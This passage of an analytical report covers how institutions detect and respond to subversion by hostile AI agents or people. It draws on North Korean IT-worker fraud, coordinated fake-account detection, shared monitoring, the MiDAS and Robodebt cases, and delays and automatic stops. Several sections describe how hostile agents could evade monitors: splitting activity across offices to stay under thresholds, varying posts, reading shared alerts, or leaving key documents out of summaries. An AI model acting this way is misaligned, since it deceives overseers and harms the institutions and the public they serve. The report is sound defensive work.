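If 100 employers each had an independent 1% chance a month of noticing, the chance that none would notice in a year would be about one in 170,000. Either real employers were much worse at noticing than that, or some of them noticed and the scheme survived. The Justice Department doesn't say how many had become suspicious, but a suspicious employer might have good reasons not to report it. Dismissing the worker quietly avoids embarrassment. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding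 North Korean IT Workers* (2026) also warns that paying a North Korean IT worker may break the law in many countries, so a company that reports the worker may be reporting its own offence.

Some employers are also reluctant to believe that they have hired a North Korean operative. Digi24's *„Mini-armata” de angajați falși a lui Kim Jong Un a invadat Europa*, a Romanian article that draws on the Financial Times, quotes Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group on a client whose worker turned out to be North Korean. The client asked Collier whether he was completely sure, because the man was one of its best employees.

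Once investigators find a laptop farm, they can easily trace the employers and stolen identities connected to it. Photographs described by Fortune (2025) show that the laptops found in the 2023 raid on Christina Chapman's home were labelled with the employer and stolen identity for each. Searching one address therefore revealed fraud at many employers that had no reason to know about one another. If a farm held laptops from 20 employers, each had a 1% chance a month of noticing the fraud, and every discovery led to a search of the address, the farm would have an 18% chance a month of being found and would last about five and a half months on average.

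In October 2024 investigators searched eight places in the Wang case and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. But eight other people charged in the Wang case were still at large in April 2026, and organisers abroad can recruit new hosts. On 31 July 2026 the United States and ten allies were still warning companies about the same workers (CP24, 2026).

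AI now helps the workers get the jobs and do them. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a group that used AI in job interviews. According to Digi24, workers have passed interviews using false video images and have used chatbots to do their tasks, sometimes for several employers at once.

AI weakens some clues more than others. The FBI alert advises employers to look for unnatural phrasing in a profile, but adds that a language model can write a convincing profile. AI can't as easily hide that several accounts share an identity document or internet address. A job platform can see those links because it holds all the accounts, whereas an employer sees only its own applicant.

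The North Korean workers are an imperfect guide to subversion because most of them wanted wages rather than influence over decisions. Some stole secrets, including controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor in early 2024. The workers also needed laptops, bank accounts and identities, which can link one job to another. An AI agent that an institution has bought as software needs none of these. An arrested person may also identify accomplices, as Montes probably did with Velazquez, but an AI agent may have no information about its copies elsewhere.

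### Fake accounts that behave alike

Social media platforms face a similar problem when one person runs hundreds of fake accounts. Each account may look ordinary, but accounts that promote the same cause tend to post the same links, images or strings of hashtags, often within seconds of one another. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, by Diogo Pacheco, Pik-Mai Hui and colleagues (2021), presents a general method for finding coordinated accounts. The method scores pairs of accounts by how much unusual behaviour they share, then looks for clusters with very high scores.

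Matching posts are harder to use as evidence of coordination when there are many pairs of accounts to compare. Suppose that two unrelated accounts have a one in 1,000 chance of posting the same link in the same minute on a given day. If the days are independent, the chance that they do so on three given days is one in a billion. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so around 500 innocent pairs would match on all three days. Requiring a match on a fourth day would reduce this to about one innocent pair for every two times the platform ran the test.

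AI makes it easy to give each account its own writing style. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found it because some accounts had mistakenly posted the chatbot's standard refusals, which any careful operator could filter out.

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues warn that groups of AI agents could maintain lasting identities and adapt to the communities they join. Because such agents would vary what they post, methods that look for copied behaviour might miss them. This is a forecast rather than a measurement of how well a real campaign has hidden.

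There is also some evidence that AI agents drift back towards behaving alike. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Gian Marco Orlando, Jinyi Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated an influence campaign on a social network. Telling the agents which other agents were on their side produced almost as much coordination as letting them discuss a plan and vote on it. As coordination grew, their messages became more alike and they promoted one another's posts closer together in time. An operator who ordered the agents not to coordinate might get a different result.

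Agents can differ in wording and timing, but they still have to serve the same party for the campaign to achieve anything. A campaign against many institutions may therefore be detectable because the decisions all benefit the same company or faction, even if no two agents give the same reasons.

### Putting the evidence together

Working in many institutions at once makes a campaign easier to find only if somebody combines their records. In the earlier payment office example, a hostile agent made about 1,380 payments before the alarm. If each office looks only at its own records, a subverter with agents in 50 such offices could limit each agent to 200 payments and make 10,000 in all, usually without setting off an alarm anywhere. A central monitor that added up the evidence from all 50 agents would reach the threshold after about 28 payments per office, or less than three days at 10 payments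 a day.

The central monitor also has to combine the right records. If it adds the hostile agents' scores to those of 500 honest agents, the honest agents' scores pull the total down and the monitor never raises an alarm. Grouping payments by the supplier's ultimate owner would work better, but the offices would have to identify suppliers in the same way and have access to reliable ownership records.

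A money launderer with accounts at several banks can keep the activity at each one unremarkable. In April 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, and six large banks launched COSMIC, a platform for sharing information about suspicious business customers. A bank can use it to ask another bank about a customer, volunteer information or place a customer on a shared watchlist.

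The main obstacle was banks' legal duty to keep customers' information secret, so Singapore had to pass a law in 2023 that permitted the sharing and protected banks that did it properly. The law still limits what they can share. At first COSMIC covered only the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. A customer's behaviour must also show enough warning signs before a bank can share information.

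These limits protect innocent customers, who might otherwise lose their accounts at six banks because of one bank's mistake. But they also restrict COSMIC to sharing suspicions rather than all the underlying evidence. It can help when one bank has become suspicious and the others haven't, but it would do little against a campaign like the one in the 50 offices, where no single office has seen enough to suspect anything.

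Sharing information about subversion also carries a risk that is less serious with ordinary launderers. A subverter who controls one member can read the alerts, learn which agents are under suspicion and withdraw the rest, or plant false alerts about honest officials. A separate body that receives reports but doesn't send them all back out would reduce this risk. The FBI has roughly this role for American companies, which it asks to report suspected North Korean workers to its field offices (FBI, 2025). This arrangement still depends on companies' willingness to report.

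### Searching from outside

Someone outside the institutions could also look for a pattern without waiting for them to share anything. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how to use open-source intelligence, meaning information anyone can lawfully obtain, to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts, including security engineers and people who investigate weapons programmes and human rights abuses.

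In one of their two scenarios, an AI agent that an institution has legitimately deployed goes beyond its intended limits. They consider this the nearer danger because AI systems already have the abilities it requires. It isn't necessarily subversion, since there may be no hidden party, but it would leave many of the same traces.

They rate 12 kinds of trace by how easy each is to collect and how much it would reveal. Activity at an inhuman pace gets a low rating because an agent can easily imitate a person's working hours. They give higher ratings to outputs that go far beyond what a task requires and to users' published conversations with AI systems. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has used such conversations to document hundreds of incidents.

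Bollinger and colleagues are most confident in monitoring network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable AI models. An agent has to contact one of these companies each time it reasons, so the company may see a campaign that spans many institutions, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. But this traffic is mainly visible to cloud companies and AI providers, not the public, and they are mostly not the organisations that look for AI risks. A subverter who runs an open model on private computers produces no such traffic.

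They propose an international monitoring network, independent of AI companies, with formal arrangements for obtaining the data those companies hold. They say that open sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They know of no confirmed case, so no one has tested their methods on one.

Government contract records may be the most useful of these sources for finding subversion. They are easy to collect, and an analyst could notice the same little-known supplier winning work in 50 towns even if no town had raised an alarm. But authorities often publish contracts weeks or months after awarding them, so the records are more likely to expose a subverter who steers business to one supplier for years than one who needs only a single contract.

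## Once an alarm sounds, can an institution act in time?

An analyst who notices one little-known supplier winning work in 50 towns has only a suspicion, and the towns will keep paying the supplier until somebody acts on it. In the earlier example of a machine-speed penetration, the institution noticed early and still lost because it responded too slowly. Whether an institution can respond in time depends on how much of the work can be done by software and how much needs a person's judgement, legal authority or a hearing.

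### The steps of a response

Staff first triage the alarms, picking out those that deserve attention. They then investigate what happened, attribute it to somebody, decide what to do, remove whoever is responsible and repair the harm.

| Step | What software can do | What needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Rank alarms and gather the records behind each | Choosing how many false alarms to accept |
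| Investigation | Read logs and reconstruct the order of events | Interviewing staff, getting a warrant for private records |
| Attribution | Link accounts, devices and payments | Establishing intent and who gave the orders |
| Decision | Apply a rule that people agreed in advance | Weighing doubtful evidence, with the authority to act on it |
| Removal | Suspend an account or shut down an AI agent | Dismissing an official, often after a hearing |
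| Repair | Restore files and list the affected decisions | Ruling on each decision that gave somebody money or rights |

An institution can respond faster by stopping the activity before finding out who was behind it, as Debian did with XZ Utils.

An AI agent has no right to a hearing, and an institution can cancel its passwords within minutes. But if the agent handles most of a benefits office's claims, shutting it down also stops most claims from being processed, which gives a manager who is unsure of the evidence a strong reason to wait. Removing a person takes longer. Most permanent US federal employees, for example, normally get 30 days' written notice of dismissal and at least seven days to reply. Their agency can usually suspend their access to files and payments in the meantime, which may be enough to stop the harm.

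Repair comes after the response lag and can take much longer. The fast agent in the payment office made 8,380 hostile payments before anyone stopped it. One official spending half an hour on each would need about two and a half years to check them all.

### How subversion slows the response

Staff at a card issuer have no reason to protect a thief, but in a subverted institution, the official who receives an alarm, or that official's boss, may work for the subverting party. In South Africa, for example, the intelligence chiefs who wanted to investigate the Guptas lost their posts.

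Sending each alarm to several people reduces the risk that a compromised official will suppress it. If one in five of the officials who might receive an alarm is compromised, an alarm sent to one official has a 20% chance of stopping there. If it goes to three officials, chosen independently, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.8%. But a subverter who controls appointments can choose all three, and telling more people also makes the subverter more likely to hear about the inquiry. Reporting to a body outside the institution avoids the problem of controlled appointments, provided that the body can act on the report.

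Honest officials may also rely on false information. If a subverted AI assistant summarizes an investigation, it can leave out the one document that matters, and the official who reads the summary will make a reasonable decision based on bad evidence.

Many of a subverter's acts are also lawful in form. A forged invoice gives an official immediate grounds to cancel a payment. But if a contract went to a qualified bidder, investigators may have to prove why somebody chose that bidder before an official can cancel it, and that can take years.

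Investigators sometimes choose to wait, as the FBI did when it watched Montes in the hope of finding others in her network. A faster suspect can do much more harm while under surveillance. Montes was arrested ten months after the Pentagon learned of the inquiry. In that time, an AI agent that makes 1,000 payments a day would make about 300,000.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The quickest way to respond is to decide cases automatically when an alarm sounds. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people guilty of benefit fraud and impose penalties, in many cases without any decision by staff.

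Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that when the state checked some of these fraud findings, 93% were wrong. That review covered 22,427 cases, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of them were not fraud. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a larger, later review, which covered 62,784 findings that the accused had not appealed.

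| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases | Share it later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure is therefore somewhat too high for the system as a whole, but the agency still reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The cases it examined, including appealed ones, involved 49,910 people.

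Most of the people who were cleared had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The software had often detected a real overpayment but couldn't determine the reason for it. In other cases, an employer had reported a worker's wages for a whole quarter, and the agency learned only later that the worker hadn't earned them during the weeks of the claim.

MiDAS did damage because its flags were treated as findings of guilt, but they could have been of some use for choosing cases to investigate. About 15% of its computer-only findings were upheld in the review, whereas only one flag in 100 was correct in the earlier base-rate example.

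Human involvement seems to have helped, but the two groups in the table may have differed in other ways, since the computer referred only some cases to investigators. The agency still reversed almost half of the findings that had gone to an investigator. A person who sees a case only after software has labelled it fraud may not be much of a check.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how this affected one person, Grant Bauserman. On 3 December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his protest. On 30 September 2015, 301 days after the first notices, it accepted that he had done nothing wrong, and it later returned his money.

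The agency stopped issuing automated findings after 22 months, but repairing the harm took much longer. It finished its review in August 2017 and began refunding $20.8 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court held that people could seek damages if the agency had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to be heard. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The approval came more than eight years after the automated findings ended. About 3,000 people were due to share the money, as Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

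### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar error with wages on a larger scale. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight when claiming benefits.

Suppose somebody earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the other half. The software averages the earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and so counts A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight out of work. The government asked people to explain such differences and recorded a debt against those who could not.

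The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Justice Jonathan Beach called the Robodebt scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The judgment quotes a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), on what happened next. On 20 February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document noting that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March, 11 days later, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that said no new law was necessary and did not mention averaging. The scheme was not stopped until more than four and a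 half years later.

The episode involved no hidden party, but it shows how little it takes to mislead an institution's leaders. An AI agent that drafts Cabinet papers could leave out an inconvenient paragraph in seconds.

Robodebt also weakens the earlier argument that complaints would soon expose a subverter who wrongly cuts off people's benefits. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected debts calculated by averaging income. The government persisted with the scheme for almost three more years. If the people who receive complaints are defending the system, complaints can shorten the detection lag without shortening the response lag much.

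The government agreed in 2020 to cancel the averaged debts, and a court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The inquiry then uncovered documents that supported a new claim that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. That claim never went to trial. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million (The New Daily, 2026). The last of them should receive their money by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

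MiDAS and Robodebt used simple software to accuse members of the public, so they are direct evidence of the harm done by acting on automated flags, but only indirect evidence about catching someone who is subverting an institution. An institution that automatically suspended its own staff could wrong far fewer people, but it would have the same difficulty establishing intent and would probably have fewer past cases on which to test its software.

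### Buying time without a verdict

An institution can also slow or pause an act without deciding whether anyone is guilty.

*The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (HM Treasury, 2024) have allowed British banks to delay suspicious payments since 30 October 2024. By the end of the business day after it receives the order, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It may then hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order, but only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or others. If the customer orders a payment on a Thursday, the bank can hold it until the following Wednesday.

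The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says that an unusual payment is a reason to make initial inquiries, but not necessarily a reason for suspicion. Prompting inquiries is the proper role of anomaly detection, and MiDAS went beyond it.

Honest customers bear some of the cost of delayed payments. The bank has to tell them about the delay and cover any resulting late fees or interest, but it doesn't have to compensate them for wider losses such as a missed investment. Firms told the regulator that a shop might think a delayed payment had been cancelled and refuse to release the goods.

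If a subverter needs money to arrive, the hold can add up to four business days to the window. The response lag stays the same, but some of it can pass before the money has gone. The rule relies on the payer being honest, which leaves a gap in cases of subversion. If a subverted finance office orders the payment, the bank will ring that office and somebody there will confirm it.

There is no good measurement yet of how well the holds work. Losses to authorised fraud in Britain rose 19% in 2025, the first full year of the new rule, though they might have risen further without it.

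The British time limit matters because a hold with no deadline can have the same effect as a refusal. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news service run by a think tank, reports from a state audit that Michigan's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payments on nearly 80% of them, or some 640,000 cases. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but an honest claimant who waits a year for unemployment benefits has gone without them when they were needed.

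A waiting period applies to every decision of a certain kind, so it works even if no alarm has sounded. British public bodies normally have to wait eight working days between announcing the winner of a large contract and signing it. Losing bidders can challenge the decision during that time, and a challenge can stop the body from signing.

A waiting period before a contract is signed adds a fixed amount of time to detect subversion. It also shortens the response, because refusing to sign a contract is much easier than cancelling one. The wait also delays honest suppliers, which could be dangerous if the contract is for emergency medicine. An exception for emergencies solves that problem but gives a subverter a reason to declare an emergency, so somebody outside the institution should have to confirm that the emergency is real.

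A daily limit on how much one account can do removes much of the advantage of speed. Suppose again that an agent in the payment office needs 5,000 payments to become entrenched, that the alarm comes after 1,380, and that the response takes seven days.

| Daily limit | Window | Detection lag | Response lag | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 payments | 5 days | 1.4 days | 7 days | −3.4 days |
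| 100 payments | 50 days | 13.8 days | 7 days | +29.2 days |

The lower limit delays the alarm by 12 days but lengthens the window by 45 days, which is enough to save the institution. However, an honest agent with 1,000 invoices then needs ten days to pay them. A subverter can also get round the limit by using ten accounts, so the limit has to cover all the accounts that one person or supplier controls. The limit must also block the next payment automatically. Knight Capital had set a limit but had not connected it to its trading systems.

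**Second approvals.** If a second person must approve an act, a subverter has to deceive or recruit that person too. This happens at a human pace, which gives the institution more time. The approver can also refuse on the spot without accusing anyone. But honest users have to wait until the approver is free, and busy approvers stop reading. Someone who receives 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, so the rule works best for a small number of important acts. An AI approver would have time to read everything, but it may share the agent's blind spots.

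**Reversible defaults.** A default settles what happens while a question is still open. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people who couldn't explain a difference in their income records were treated as owing the money. The Royal Commission into the scheme recommended that the government generally not collect a debt while somebody is disputing it. If the debt turns out to be real, the government can still collect it later.

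Defaults that favour the claimant can be expensive. Michigan overpaid more than $6 billion in unemployment benefits after March 2020 on claims it should have flagged for review, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023). The state, which had earlier punished too many people for fraud, was now checking too few. The Detroit Free Press reports that the agency had turned off an anomaly-detection tool for a time. The governor ordered the agency to use such a tool consistently, this time to select claims for further review before payment.

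Inside an institution, it helps if access and special powers expire by default. If an agent's permission to approve payments lasts 90 days and somebody independent must renew it, the permission will expire on average 45 days after suspicion arises on a random day, even if no one agrees on any other response. This caps the response lag, provided that the subverter doesn't control the renewal. The drawbacks are that honest staff have to keep reapplying, and the person who renews their access may start approving requests without looking.

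### Automatic stops or enforced delays?

These measures reflect a disagreement about how to deal with AI agents. Some rely on software that acts at once, on the view that only an automatic response can match machine speed. Others make everybody wait, on the view that institutions should slow important acts enough for people to examine them.

Past attacks and market failures support using automatic stops when harm is already under way. Card-scoring software and circuit breakers can act without waiting for a person. The five-minute theft that Microsoft described was over before any committee could have met, and at DIVD an alarm sounded promptly but nobody acted on it until the next day.

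If these stops are brief and easy to undo, they work even when most alarms are false. Suppose a monitor in the payment office flags 101 accounts, only one of them hostile. If the office paused them all for a day, it would lose 100 days of honest work but prevent up to 1,000 hostile payments. Dismissing everyone responsible for the accounts would remove the guilty person but also punish 100 innocent people.

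A subverter can also exploit automatic stops. If three alarms suspend an account, a subverter who can plant suspicious records can get an investigator's account suspended. Short suspensions and quick appeals to somebody outside the institution reduce the harm, but the danger grows with the importance of the account.

Enforced delay doesn't depend on anyone recognising the hostile act, which is an advantage. The XZ Utils case is good evidence for it, because Linux distributions try out new software in test editions first, and this gave Freund time to find the backdoor before it reached most users. Delay is also the main protection against irreversible acts.

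But a delay helps only if someone uses the time to investigate. It also binds only those who go through the institution's procedures, so it doesn't slow an intruder who copies files without permission. And if the institution slows all its important decisions equally, it will also slow the decision to suspend a subverter. Temporary protective acts, such as freezing an account, should therefore be exempt from the wait and open to review afterwards.

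The better choice depends on how fast the harm happens, whether anyone can undo it, and what a mistake would do to an innocent person.

| Kind of act | Better response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments, logins and requests for single files | Automatic refusal | An honest user can prove who they are and try again |
| Copying or deleting data in bulk | Automatic pause, then a human check | The harm takes minutes and may be permanent |
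| Large transfers, contracts and software releases | A short delay for all of them | The act may look lawful, and a few days usually cost little |
| Senior appointments and changes to who oversees whom | A longer delay and outside approval | A mistake could entrench the subverter |
| Fraud findings, penalties and dismissals | A human decision after a chance to reply | MiDAS and Robodebt took years to put right |

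Automatic stops and delays don't work well against an agent that makes thousands of small, lawful decisions with a slight bias, such as one that approves doubtful claims from one region more often than from another. No single decision would justify an automatic stop, and delaying every claim would hurt the people who depend on the money. A benefits office could instead limit how many claims one agent decides and have outsiders recheck a random sample. This would take longer, but the office would not have to pause anyone's benefits.
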